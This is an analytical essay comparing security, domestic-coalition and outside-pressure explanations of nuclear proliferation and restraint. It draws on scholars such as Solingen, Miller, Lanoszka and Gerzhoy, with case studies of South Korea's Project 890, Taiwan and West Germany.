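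38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) suggests that the decisive difference between North Korea and countries such as Iraq, Syria and Iran may have been how willing threatened states were to use force. That willingness can also lead to mistakes, because a government that expects to lose little by attacking may do so on weak evidence. Debs and Monteiro give the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example, since Iraq was not developing nuclear weapons at the time.

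### What makes an ally believable

Much of this depends on how a government judges its protector. Lanoszka (2018) argues in *Atomic Assurance* that it looks above all at the protector's troops, because alliance treaties are often vague and a nuclear promise is easy to doubt. Troops already in the country can slow an invasion, and their deaths would put pressure on their own government to fight. The French general Ferdinand Foch made the point about deaths before the First World War, when he said that France needed only one British soldier and would make sure he was killed.

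Troops also help the protector restrain its ally. A strong guarantee may encourage the ally to provoke its enemies, and joint planning makes such behavior easier to notice and restrain.

Lanoszka argues that American troops reassure an ally more than American nuclear weapons based on its soil do. If a protector decides alone to withdraw many of its troops, it can therefore renew an ally's interest in building a bomb, even if the nuclear promise has not changed. In the mid-1950s President Eisenhower wanted to rely more on nuclear weapons and less on ground forces, and American newspapers reported plans for large troop cuts in Europe. West Germany soon joined France and Italy in a short-lived project to develop nuclear weapons.

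Lanoszka thinks it is much easier to prevent an ally's interest in nuclear weapons than to end it. A protector that has just shown it wants to leave will struggle to convince anyone that it will stay, and threatening to leave altogether makes the ally more afraid of being abandoned. The protector's best remaining tool is the ally's economic or technological dependence on it, but even that may not be enough. Debs and Monteiro attribute West Germany's restraint to American pressure, but Lanoszka finds that domestic politics better explains its decisions about the NPT. His theory therefore explains why allies become interested in the bomb better than it explains why they stop, which is what Solingen's theory was built to explain.

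Alliances with the United States did not remove all interest in nuclear weapons. Lanoszka counts about thirty states that at least considered the bomb, and more than half were aligned with Washington. By the 1970s, five of its fourteen NATO allies had considered the bomb, compared with one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance. However, many American allies were rich industrial countries, so the difference partly reflects which states could afford to consider a bomb.

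Even allies that host a protector's troops can doubt its protection. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* (Farago 2025) cites a November 2022 poll in which 53 per cent of South Koreans thought the United States would answer a North Korean nuclear attack on the South with nuclear weapons if American territory was not at risk. But 54 per cent thought it would hold back if North Korea could retaliate against American territory. In another poll, in April 2023, more than 56 per cent favoured a South Korean bomb. American troops were stationed in South Korea throughout this period. Voters do not make nuclear policy directly, but these answers suggest that a protector's own exposure to attack matters as well as its troops.

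### Whether security lies behind domestic politics

Farago mainly disputes Sagan, who proposed domestic politics and international norms as alternatives to the security explanation. Farago accepts that domestic politics and norms influence nuclear decisions but argues that security concerns shape both. In India, disputes among politicians and officials delayed a nuclear test until ten years after China's, and growing fear of China helped settle those disputes. Ukraine gave up its Soviet weapons partly because by 1994 a new nuclear state risked being treated as an outcast, but Ukraine also insisted on written security assurances.

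Farago does not discuss Solingen, but the argument could apply to her coalitions too. Exporters probably have more influence in a country that feels safe, and a frightened public may listen more to generals and nationalists. If so, coalitions would only be a means by which threats affect nuclear policy.

The evidence shows that security was a factor in each decision, which few scholars deny, but it does not rule out that domestic politics had its own effect. In Farago's account of Argentina, politics and security affected each other. Defeat in the Falklands War helped to bring down the military government, and the change of government then eased Argentina's relations with other countries, including Britain. It would be arbitrary to call either one the underlying cause.

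Another problem is what counts as security. For North Korea in the early 1990s, Farago counts rescuing the economy so that the Kim regime could survive as part of security. Solingen would call this political survival. If security covers everything a government needs to stay in power, any evidence for the security explanation would also support a domestic one, and vice versa, so the two could never be tested against each other.

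### Solingen's objections

Solingen criticized neorealism before Debs and Monteiro published their theory. She argues that neorealism should work best on questions of national survival, so exceptions there are especially damaging to it. She also thinks the documents are biased in its favour, because leaders would rather justify a nuclear decision by the national interest than by their own wish to stay in office.

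She lists Vietnam, Singapore, Chile, Egypt and Jordan among the many states that had external conflicts and no guarantee from a great power, yet did not build nuclear weapons. These cases are a serious problem for Waltz. Debs and Monteiro can answer that such states were too weak to be allowed a bomb. That is plausible for Egypt, which had Israel next door, but much less so for Chile, where the better answer is that the threat was not grave enough. But a theory that can use either answer for any weak state that abstained is hard to disprove.

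The evidence does little to settle which of those answers is right. Most of the states studied in *Nuclear Politics* had a nuclear programme with a military side. The book gives only brief accounts of four states that might have been expected to start one and did not: Greece, Saudi Arabia, Spain and Turkey. Debs and Monteiro also argue that adversaries rarely need to threaten an attack openly, because weak governments foresee it and give up. That may well be true, but unspoken threats leave historians few documents, as do cases where a finance minister quietly blocks a weapons proposal.

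Solingen also argues that guarantees are neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. Britain, France, Pakistan and North Korea built weapons despite commitments from a superpower, while Egypt, Libya, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear efforts without one. These examples do not refute Debs and Monteiro, who expect that a partial guarantee will sometimes make a bomb possible and that unthreatened states will abstain without any guarantee. The weak point in their theory is its standard for adequate protection. They allow that a well-protected ally may still want the bomb if it has security aims that its protector does not share, as France did. Most allies have some such aim, so a scholar could probably find one to explain any ally's bomb after the fact.

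Her complaint that scholars decide how much danger was enough only after a state has tested a weapon applies more to the theory's treatment of threats than to its treatment of allies. In the coding rules for their 2014 article, Monteiro and Debs identify allies by a fixed procedure. They find the latest crisis in which the state and its adversary were on opposite sides and record which side a nuclear power took. If there was no such crisis, they turn to formal alliances. This can produce odd results, such as counting the United States as Morocco's informal ally against Algeria in 1993 because of how Morocco and Algeria had viewed the American role in a crisis of 1975–76. But another researcher with the same records should reach the same answer, whether or not it suits the theory.

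Monteiro and Debs have no such procedure for identifying adversaries. They read the history of each case to find which countries the government itself saw as threats that could justify nuclear weapons. A government that built a bomb will almost always have named an enemy, so Solingen's objection is strong here.

The two authors, however, found no enemy that would explain Argentina's nuclear programme, and attribute it to a desire for autonomy and economic development. They explain the country's acceptance of inspections by President Menem's decision to align it with the United States. This explanation is close to Solingen's and relies little on any change in military danger.

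Lanoszka's theory is less vulnerable to her criticism, because anyone can date a troop withdrawal without knowing what the ally did next. But he also needs triggers other than troop withdrawals, because Japan's interest in nuclear weapons grew after China's first nuclear test in 1964 and as the American war in Vietnam went badly.

Debs and Monteiro object that Solingen does not explain why some inward-looking governments, such as those of China, Pakistan and North Korea, built nuclear weapons while those of Egypt, Iraq and Libya did not. She has no good answer, because her theory concerns which governments move towards the bomb, not which ones succeed. Solingen also makes an exception for liberalizing states whose inward-looking neighbours seek nuclear weapons, and Debs and Monteiro object that South Korea stayed non-nuclear even after North Korea armed. This objection is less damaging, because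 the exception means only that such a state might build a bomb, not that it will.

### Domestic politics as a filter

Solingen thinks governments see threats through their own domestic politics. Iraq's leaders after Saddam Hussein did not necessarily see Iran as he had, and Japanese leaders may view a China that trades with them differently from the closed China of Mao. The balance of power alone did not determine Japan's choice in the 1960s, since it was consistent with building a bomb, relying on the United States or doing neither. She regards versions of realism that include domestic politics as compatible with her theory.

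One way to combine the two views is to start with a threat, which gives a government a reason to consider the bomb. The ruling coalition then judges how serious the danger is and what a programme would cost its supporters. Adversaries and allies affect whether the government can complete the programme. In Debs and Monteiro's comparison of benefits and costs, lost exports and loans would count as costs, and they would matter more if the government's own supporters bore them.

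Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto described such a trade-off for Pakistan in 1974. He said that if the country were satisfied with its conventional arms, "we would not hazard our economic future" on a nuclear programme. He had a reason to put it this way, because Pakistan was then pressing Washington to sell it weapons. Still, his statement implies that a nuclear programme carried an economic cost and that military danger could outweigh it.

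Scholars can test the combined account only with cases where one cause changes and the other does not. If the coalition changes while the danger stays the same, Solingen expects a change in nuclear policy and the security theorists do not. Argentina in 1990 supports her, if Monteiro and Debs are right that it had no serious enemy before or after. If the danger grows under the same coalition, the security theorists expect more interest in nuclear weapons. South Korea supports them, since Lanoszka traces its weapons programme to President Nixon's troop withdrawals, and the export-minded Park Chung-hee was in power before and after.

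Such comparisons fail if scholars measure danger by what leaders said about it. A nationalist government that exaggerates a threat will then count as threatened, and the effects of its nationalism will be attributed to security threats. Monteiro and Debs's way of identifying adversaries has this problem. A fairer test would measure danger by things that leaders cannot easily exaggerate, such as neighbouring armies, recent wars and the number of allied troops in the country. It would compare governments that faced similar dangers but had different supporters.

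## The outside-pressure explanation: dependence on the United States makes states yield

Park Chung-hee started South Korea's nuclear weapons programme and later gave it up. When he stopped, he still relied on exporters, and North Korea was no less dangerous. The outside-pressure explanation is that he stopped because the United States had found out about the programme and threatened to withhold things South Korea needed.

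On this view, trade restrains governments because a powerful state can threaten to cut it off. Suppose two countries sell most of their exports to the United States, but only one government relies on exporters to stay in power. Solingen would expect only that government to avoid the bomb. If outside pressure explains restraint, both should avoid it, because the United States can do the same damage to both countries.

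### Why the visible record of sanctions misleads

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of American sanctions has deterred governments that depend heavily on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible. These governments have known roughly what penalties a programme would bring. In Miller's account, sanctions have rarely stopped programmes already under way because the governments that started them had little to lose.

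This is a selection effect, because governments deterred by the threat of sanctions never appear in the record of sanctions imposed. Suppose ten governments would like a bomb, and six of them depend on the United States. All ten would start programmes if there were no threat, but a credible threat makes the six hold back. Washington sanctions the other four, and one gives up. Counting only the sanctions imposed gives one success in four and misses the six governments that the threat kept from starting.

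The argument is convenient for anyone who wants to defend sanctions, because it allows failed sanctions to count as evidence that the policy works. Miller therefore needs a test that could show the argument is wrong. He uses data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The timing of any restraint is important evidence. If dependent states avoid the bomb only because they are friendly or feel safe, they should have avoided it before the late 1970s too. Dependence should make a difference only after that, when the threat of sanctions became credible, if the threat is what restrains them.

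In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and Nuclear Proliferation*, Miller (2014) reports that states dependent on the United States have been less likely to seek nuclear weapons since the sanctions policies began. He also finds that this deterrent effect accounts for most of the decline in new nuclear programmes. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of him, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

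The kind of country seeking nuclear weapons also changed after American policy hardened. Miller, quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), lists friends and allies such as South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan, Israel and France among the earlier seekers. The recent ones he lists, Iran, North Korea, Iraq and Libya, were all outside American influence.

Some countries do not fit these lists neatly. Libya began seeking a bomb around 1970, before the penalties existed. The political scientist Christopher Way, whose list of weapons programmes many scholars use, dates the Argentine and Brazilian programmes from 1978, just after Congress acted. Miller himself counts both countries as American allies. Hymans would exclude Argentina from any list of weapons programmes, but Brazil would remain.

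New programmes are so rare that a few disputed cases can matter a great deal. Figures in Miller (2017) imply about 15 starts between 1954 and 2000, in roughly 6,200 country-years (one country observed for one year). In one of his tests, on nuclear power, leaving out Iran alone moved a result from near the usual threshold of statistical significance to well short of it.

Even if the timing is right, it does not distinguish Miller's theory from Solingen's. He describes the states that have pursued weapons since the late 1970s as "insulated, inward-looking regimes", which is close to her category, so the two theories predict much the same list of countries. Miller's explanation is that these governments went ahead because Washington had little to withhold from them, while Solingen points to how little the people who kept them in power had to lose.

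Another difficulty is that Miller's measure of dependence includes more than economic ties. In a roundtable on Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, Andrew Coe describes dependence as coming from trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019). If the troops matter most, Miller's results support the outside-pressure explanation but provide little evidence about economic integration.

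Miller allows that the threat of sanctions can stop a programme already under way, but only if the state depends on the United States and underestimated the risk of sanctions when it began. Taiwan, which started well before the laws of the 1970s, is one of his examples. His theory predicts that such a programme will end soon after the threat becomes clear.

He also thinks that rewards work less well than sanctions. Coe doubts this because sanctions make the bomb less attractive and rewards make doing without it more attractive, so both should work under similar conditions. Solingen also gives rewards an important role.

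### Threatening to leave an ally

A country with a hostile army on its border fears losing American protection more than anything else Washington could withdraw. In the usual version of the security explanation, a guarantee of protection removes an ally's reason to build a bomb. Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that a guarantee may not be enough, because an ally that doubts it still has a reason to build, and that the protector may also have to threaten to leave if the ally goes ahead.

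Gerzhoy's case is West Germany between 1954 and 1969. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on West German soil, but this did not rule out making them elsewhere with partners. The country faced a large Soviet army and could not defend itself without American troops. Gerzhoy argues that American threats to abandon West Germany helped keep it from getting its own nuclear weapons.

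Such a threat works only if the ally depends on the protector and believes that, if it complies, the protector will stay. An ally that expects to lose its protection anyway has a strong reason to build a bomb quickly. This second condition partly answers Lanoszka's objection that threats of abandonment frighten allies into wanting the bomb more. However, a government cannot easily threaten to leave while sounding committed to staying.

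West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969, about five weeks after Willy Brandt, a Social Democrat, replaced a Christian Democratic chancellor whose party was divided over the treaty. American pressure had gone on for years by then, so the change of government better explains the timing, which fits Lanoszka's emphasis on domestic politics. Gerzhoy could reply that the pressure had ruled out a German bomb long before the signing.

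West Germany was one of the world's largest exporters in the 1960s, but trade plays little part in Gerzhoy's explanation. His theory is close to that of Debs and Monteiro, who also think a protector can force an ally to stop seeking nuclear weapons. It is an outside-pressure explanation because the ally still wants the bomb but yields to a threat.

### The American laws and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

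A threat to cut off a friendly country is hard to believe if the president needs that country for something else. In the 1970s Congress tried to solve this by making the penalties automatic.

The Symington Amendment of 1976 cut off most American economic and military aid to any country that bought or sold enrichment or reprocessing technology without accepting safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. Under the Glenn Amendment of 1977, a country that traded in reprocessing technology lost aid even if it accepted safeguards. The amendment also required a cut-off if a state without recognised nuclear status exploded a nuclear device. The penalties for buying and selling technology could therefore apply years before a country had a bomb. Presidents could waive them under certain conditions, and the United States waived its early sanctions on Pakistan when other interests seemed more important.

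These amendments could hurt only countries that received aid, which Japan and West Germany did not. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 reached further by making American nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a country's nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. After a transition of about two years, it applied to existing contracts too, so a country could lose the fuel for a reactor it had already built. India lost American fuel for its Tarapur power station this way, but France agreed in 1982 to supply it instead.

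One exporter's refusal may accomplish little if another will sell, as happened with Tarapur. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, created in 1975, was meant to get exporters to act together. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Gheorghe writes that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain moved quickly to set it up, while France and West Germany joined only under pressure. The guidelines of January 1976 discouraged members from selling enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that had none, and called for inspections of any they did sell. Members could still export reactors. In 1992 the group also began requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's facilities as a condition of new sales.

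The Soviet role is a problem for any account that credits Washington alone for nuclear restraint. Miller thinks the United States began to oppose even its friends getting the bomb because the Chinese test of 1964 and the Indian test of 1974 made officials fear that one new nuclear state would lead to another. Coe replies that Washington also needed Soviet help. If it had let its friends build nuclear weapons, Moscow would have let its own friends do the same. Both superpowers would then have lost influence over their allies, so they were better off stopping everyone.

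The Soviet Union did have allies to restrain. Romania's prime minister told Soviet leaders in March 1967 that Romania had no plans to build nuclear weapons because it could not, and that it probably would if it could. Gheorghe reports that the Soviet Union then tried to limit Romania's ambitions by exporting a power station to it, much as the United States used exports to keep some control over its own customers.

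### How power reactors create dependence

A country that buys reactors learns skills useful for a weapons programme, but it may come to need foreign fuel. Miller argues in his 2017 article that these effects roughly cancel out. From 1954 to 2000, the chance that a country would start a weapons programme in a given year was 0.17 per cent if it had a working power reactor and 0.25 per cent if it did not. When he also counts reactors under construction, countries with nuclear power look more likely to start a programme, at 0.51 per cent against 0.20 per cent. But that difference shrinks greatly once he controls for wealth and industrial capacity.

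Part of Miller's explanation is that nuclear power programmes attract attention. He examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in about 15 per cent of assessments of countries with a power programme, compared with 52 per cent for countries without one. The assessments of countries with power programmes were not much more accurate overall, because 48 per cent were overestimates, but an overestimate also invites pressure. Among states seeking weapons, those with power programmes were under American sanctions in 29 per cent of country-years, compared with 8.9 per cent for those without.

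The rest of Miller's explanation concerns dependence on imported nuclear fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Most of the others could lose a large part of their electricity supply if exporters cut them off. They could build their own enrichment plants, but doing so would itself raise suspicion.

Sweden became dependent on the United States almost by accident. In the late 1940s it planned a power programme that would also produce plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s its reactors used American heavy water, and using them for weapons would have violated the spirit of the supply agreement. Sweden also lacked a reprocessing plant, which would not have made commercial sense until about 1975. By 1963 officials had concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium and ordinary water would be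 cheaper. These reactors needed American fuel, which came with American inspections. Washington kept the fuel cheap partly to encourage such choices.

Pressure worked on Sweden without an open threat, because a series of sensible commercial decisions left the country with fewer ways to make a bomb. Miller accepts that dependence was only one of several reasons for Sweden's restraint.

He also found that countries with nuclear power have had lower trade openness than other countries and have been less likely to receive American aid. A country can therefore have fairly low trade openness and still need foreign suppliers to run its power stations. Studies that measure dependence only by total trade will miss this.

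France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all built nuclear weapons while they had nuclear power programmes. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid, whatever they did about the bomb, so they saw little to gain by stopping. Gerzhoy identifies the same problem in alliances, where a penalty gives a government no reason to comply if it expects to suffer the penalty anyway.

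### When suppliers compete

India shows how a buyer could avoid becoming dependent on any one country. According to Gheorghe, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy commission, made exporters compete with each other in the 1950s. France offered to help build a research reactor over five years under French authority. Britain then supplied a better design in 1955 and left India more control. Bhabha visited Moscow the same year, while the Americans were trying to arrange a sale of their own, and Indian officials made sure that Washington heard about the Soviet terms. India refused international safeguards on what it bought. The plutonium for its 1974 test came from a Canadian-supplied reactor, and India separated it with technology from the United States.

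Gheorghe argues that competition of this kind largely determines how many states get the bomb. Exporters that fear losing a sale lower their prices and relax their conditions. Great powers can stop this by organising the exporters into a cartel. This is easier when the great powers are not bitter rivals. She counts seven new nuclear states between 1945 and 1974 (an average of one every four years), two between 1975 and 1990 (one every eight years), and only North Korea between 1991 and 2014 (one in 24 years).

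The slowdown fits Gheorghe's theory, but over the same years the NPT also came into force, Congress passed its laws and many developing countries turned to exports. Julia Macdonald, another participant in the roundtable, makes a similar point about Miller's argument, since the sanctions it relies on arrived at almost the same time as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Gheorghe also assumes that some governments want the bomb, mainly for security, and explains only whether they can get it. Her theory therefore cannot account for countries such as Japan, which has enrichment and reprocessing technology but no bomb.

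Gheorghe and Miller disagree about sanctions. Gheorghe thinks they will usually fail if a determined government can still buy what it needs, as North Korea and Iran did when they obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan. Miller thinks Washington can make up for a weak position in the reactor market with other leverage, such as access to finance, and can press other suppliers to stop selling. These arguments are partly about different countries. A government that depends on American markets may hold back even if someone offers it an enrichment plant, while North Korea had little access to those markets to lose.

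*The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter 2023) applies the point about rival suppliers to every kind of pressure. The United States must be strong compared with other great powers as well as with its target, because otherwise the target can turn to one of them for trade or protection. Countries that want reactors can often buy them from another power. Of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, the United States supplied four, while China and Russia supplied 19. In 2014 the United States wanted Vietnam to promise not to enrich uranium, but had to settle for a statement that was not legally binding, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors on easier terms.

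### How to tell the three explanations apart

A government that never started a programme is poor evidence for any of the explanations, since it probably left few records of why it didn't. Programmes that began and then stopped are more useful, because historians can compare the date of the decision to stop with the dates of foreign threats and changes of government.

Even before any ambassador has complained, a finance minister who opposes the bomb may be reacting to a law that Congress has already passed. Such opposition supports Solingen more strongly if it comes from groups that also wanted to shrink the nuclear agencies for domestic reasons. Secret work after a promise to stop suggests that the government still wanted a bomb, which counts against her explanation if the same liberalizing coalition is in power. But scientists sometimes continue without their leaders' approval, so secret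 work is weaker evidence of what the government wanted if its leaders didn't order it.

The best way to test Solingen's explanation against Miller's is to compare states that depend equally on the United States but have different ruling coalitions. Testing either one against the security explanation also requires that the states face similar dangers. Few pairs of countries meet both conditions.

| Observation | Coalition explanation | Security explanation | Outside-pressure explanation |
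|---|---|---|---|
| Does the programme stop before or after a foreign threat to punish it? | It can stop before one, especially after a change of coalition or economic strategy | It stops when danger eases, protection improves or an attack becomes likely | It stops soon after a threat that the government believes |
| Do domestic groups oppose it unprompted? | Yes, especially exporters, banks and finance ministries | Not necessarily; objections mainly concern the country's safety | Few object until they expect a foreign penalty |
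| Does work resume in secret? | Not while a liberalizing coalition is firmly in power | Yes, if the danger remains and protection is doubtful | Yes, if leaders think they can escape detection |
| Do equally dependent states with different coalitions behave differently? | Yes, inward-looking governments go further | Only if they face different dangers or have different protection | No, if the threats against them are equally credible |

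## East Asia: what stopped South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, and not North Korea

South Korea, Taiwan and Japan all grew rich by exporting, relied on American protection and needed American help with nuclear power. All three explanations therefore predict that these countries would not build nuclear weapons, and none of the countries did. Solingen points out that they are easy cases for the alliance explanation, because these alliances worked. They are just as easy for her own theory, because their governments were strongly committed to exports. The order of events is more informative than the outcome, and so is a comparison with North Korea, which was in the same dangerous region but had a very different economy.

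### South Korea's doubts about American troops

In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill President Park Chung-hee at his official residence. Park wanted the United States to promise automatic retaliation for any similar raid, but Cyrus Vance, whom President Johnson had sent to Seoul, refused. Lanoszka notes that Park still did not start a nuclear weapons programme at that point.

President Park Chung-hee started a nuclear weapons programme after the United States decided to withdraw troops from South Korea. In August 1969 President Nixon assured Park that American commitments would not shrink, but within months he told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to cut the American force there by half. The next year the United States announced that about 20,000 of its roughly 60,000 soldiers would leave by mid-1971. Park had sent as many as 50,000 soldiers to fight alongside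 American forces in Vietnam, and he had expected this to protect him from such cuts. In August 1970 the American vice president, Spiro Agnew, said in Seoul that all the troops would go within five years. That month Park's government set up a defence research agency and a secret weapons committee. By 1972 it was running a nuclear weapons programme called Project 890.

Lanoszka blames the loss of the troops, because the North had been hostile for years and the number of American nuclear weapons in South Korea had not changed. He has no document in which Park gives that reason, and relies on the timing and on Park's repeated protests to American officials.

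The start of Project 890 is hard to explain with Solingen's theory. Lanoszka argues that by her reasoning Park should never have begun, because he had staked his rule on export growth. Solingen could reply that a secret programme does not hurt exporters until foreigners discover it. But a bomb deters nobody while it stays secret, so Park must have expected the programme to hurt exports eventually, or hoped that other governments would accept a finished weapon.

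### The French plant and the Canadian reactors

Project 890 needed plutonium. South Korea arranged to buy a small reprocessing plant from the French company Saint-Gobain and was negotiating with Canada for CANDU power reactors. American officials thought it easier to divert plutonium-bearing fuel from a CANDU than from the usual American design. Canada and the United States had been nervous about such sales since India's 1974 nuclear test, which relied on a Canadian reactor.

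The best account of what followed comes from American files. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, summarizes 28 of them for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. In November 1974 Kissinger's staff reported that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977, though the staff thought 1980 was more realistic. Two months later, an American intelligence study concluded that South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them within ten years.

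Canada acted first, refusing to sell the reactors until South Korea ratified the NPT, which it had signed in 1968. South Korea ratified in April 1975. Jang, in *Bringing Seoul into the Non-Proliferation Regime*, finds that the South Korean government had agreed to do so by early March, before Washington applied serious pressure. Canadian diplomats told the Americans that Park had decided largely because of the reactor sale, though they had an interest in taking the credit.

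This changes Solingen's 1994 account, which she wrote before most of these files were public. In her version, the United States threatened a major break in economic relations, and the coalition behind Park responded by cancelling the weapons programme and ratifying the treaty. In fact, South Korea ratified several months before the main American threats and continued the weapons programme for more than a year afterwards. The pressure that produced ratification was still economic, but it came from the home government of a company that wanted to sell reactors.

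Park kept the French contract for a reprocessing plant after ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allowed him to own such a plant under inspection. He may have hoped to get close to a bomb without openly breaking the treaty. In a State Department memorandum published by the National Security Archive, American officials described the plant as a key element of a weapons programme and said that South Korea had no economic need for it.

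In late summer 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked Seoul to cancel the reprocessing plant. He could warn that Congress would otherwise refuse loans for American-built reactors, beginning with Kori-2, the country's second reactor. The credits at stake were worth 249 million dollars, according to another memorandum from the National Security Archive. France had already said it would accept cancellation if Saint-Gobain recovered its costs, and one French official remarked that there was little money in selling reprocessing plants.

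Seoul refused. On 8 September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, said that the plant was only for study and that Japan was doing the same. In October an American official told the South Korean ambassador that the plant could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador called this "devastating" and admitted that his government might have to cancel, but the government refused again soon afterwards. Kissinger's advisers thought Seoul was partly bluffing, and in December he decided to press harder.

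Park gave up the plant early in 1976 because of strong American opposition, according to South Korean foreign ministry papers cited in Yoon's *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (2008). The National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017) credits Canada and France as well as the United States. Choi and Lee's *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (2024) also treats the affair as more than a dispute between Seoul and Washington. In December 1976, again under American pressure, Park suspended Project 890 itself.

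### What moved Park

Scholars still disagree about which threat or promise mattered most. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, the United States threatened to rupture the alliance. Lanoszka finds no American document containing such a threat, and the clearest accounts of one come from interviews conducted decades later. He puts more trust in a note by the British ambassador in Seoul, who wrote that Sneider had told him the United States would cut off all economic assistance and withdraw its nuclear weapons from South Korea if the South Koreans went ahead.

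In *The Failed Plan*, Han (2023) argues that Washington won Park over by offering cooperation on nuclear energy. He rejects the view that promises of military protection persuaded Park, because its proponents show only that the promises and Park's retreat came at about the same time. Timing alone would be weak evidence for Han's explanation too, but the American files contain more direct evidence. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, written by two members of Kissinger's staff, describes a plan to tell the South Koreans that they could lose the Kori-2 loan over the reprocessing plant. No comparable document describes an offer of troops in exchange for giving up the plant.

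The loan mattered because South Korea relied heavily on imported energy and the price of oil had just risen steeply. According to Lanoszka, imports supplied more than half of the country's energy by the early 1970s, up from less than a tenth before industrialization. American reactors suited South Korea best, and the United States dominated the market for the enriched uranium they ran on. A government less committed to industrial growth might have done without the reactors. This is Solingen's strongest point about South Korea, because it explains why a threat to withhold a loan could work on a government that feared invasion.

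However, Park also needed American soldiers and weapons, and would have needed them under any economic policy. A protectionist government in Seoul might therefore have given in as well, perhaps after a different threat. Lodal and Elliott doubted that pressure over the plant would be enough, and warned Kissinger that South Korea would still have its basic reasons for wanting a bomb.

### Whether anyone in Seoul objected first

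If Solingen is right, exporters, bankers or economic ministers should have opposed the bomb before Washington forced the issue. Burr's summaries of the 28 documents don't mention anyone from these groups doing so. The South Koreans in the documents are mostly diplomats, nuclear scientists and the science minister. Nearly all defended the plant, and officials at the nuclear research institute asked whether the United States could keep their country out of a "legitimate business".

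The documents contain one hint of an earlier disagreement. In July 1974 an official in the South Korean foreign ministry's treaties office told the American embassy that the country's intelligence agency and defence ministry opposed ratifying the NPT. Presumably someone else in the government favoured it, but the official did not say that the economic ministries did, and diplomats could have wanted ratification for their own reasons.

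This silence is only weak evidence against Solingen, since a minister who objected in private would have had little reason to tell a foreign embassy. Park's own papers might record such an objection, but Burr says nobody is sure what happened to them after Park's assassination in 1979. Park also kept the project secret, so most exporters could not have objected to it.

The secrecy does weaken one part of the theory, because supporters who do not know about a programme can restrain a leader only if he anticipates their reaction. Park ran Project 890 for about four years, so either he did not expect a strong reaction or he was more worried about the troop withdrawal.

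### The work that continued

Jimmy Carter won the US presidency in November 1976 after promising to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. That same month, according to a historian whom Lanoszka cites, Park told his senior economic adviser to quietly develop a complete nuclear industry. If this account is right, at least one senior economic official was helping with sensitive nuclear work instead of resisting it. In December the government founded an institute to study reprocessing and fuel production. Ministers also began to hint in public that South Korea might make its own decision about nuclear weapons.

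It is unclear how much of this was weapons work. A country building several reactors had civilian reasons to learn about fuel, and the hints may have been meant to persuade Carter to drop his withdrawal plan. In June 1978 the CIA reported that officials in the nuclear research community wanted to keep the weapons option open while giving in to American wishes about which projects to pursue. Carter eventually dropped the plan. South Korean scientists nevertheless experimented with plutonium and enriched uranium in violation of safeguards, in some cases in the early 1980s, after Park's death.

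The country's leaders may not have approved those later experiments. Park's instruction of November 1976 is stronger evidence, because his economic strategy had not changed since January, when he gave up the French plant, but the size of the American force was again in doubt.

### Taiwan and Yager's question

Taiwan had even more reason than South Korea to fear its neighbour, since China claimed the whole island and tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. In the late 1960s Taiwanese military planners proposed building a reactor and a plant to separate plutonium. Wu Ta-you, a physicist who advised President Chiang Kai-shek on science, objected that the scheme would cost far more than the planners admitted. The government set aside the original plan, but it bought a Canadian research reactor much like the one that produced the plutonium for India's bomb and began work on a small reprocessing laboratory.

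Wu's criticism came before the American campaign against the programme and was partly about money. Solingen also reports evidence of other opposition to nuclear weapons inside Taiwan. This supports her theory better than anything in the South Korean files does. But Wu was a scientist and did not speak for exporters, and the government went ahead with a smaller version of what he had criticized.

Taiwan retreated when the United States intervened. In September 1976, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that Taiwan would not reprocess spent fuel. The following year, after American officials demanded more, Taiwan dismantled its reprocessing laboratory and temporarily shut down the research reactor.

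Joseph Yager, a former American diplomat, thought Taiwan had wanted the option of building a bomb more than the bomb itself. He asked why its leaders "yield[ed] so readily to U.S. demands". Solingen answers that their party, the Kuomintang, had based its rule on growth and stability. It needed foreign investment, favourable access to export markets and imported nuclear technology. It also used export earnings to build up large foreign currency reserves, which helped the island survive its diplomatic isolation. American pressure had failed in other countries, so she thinks it must have worked in Taiwan because of domestic conditions.

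A simpler explanation is that Taiwan had hardly anyone but the United States to turn to. It lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971, and one government after another transferred recognition to Beijing. The United States supplied most of its weapons and reactor fuel and bought a large part of its exports. Even a Taiwanese government that cared nothing for exports would have needed the weapons. Because Washington could cut off both trade and arms, historians cannot tell from the outcome alone which threat mattered more. To separate the two explanations, they would have to show that Taipei feared for its trade more than for its arms supplies.

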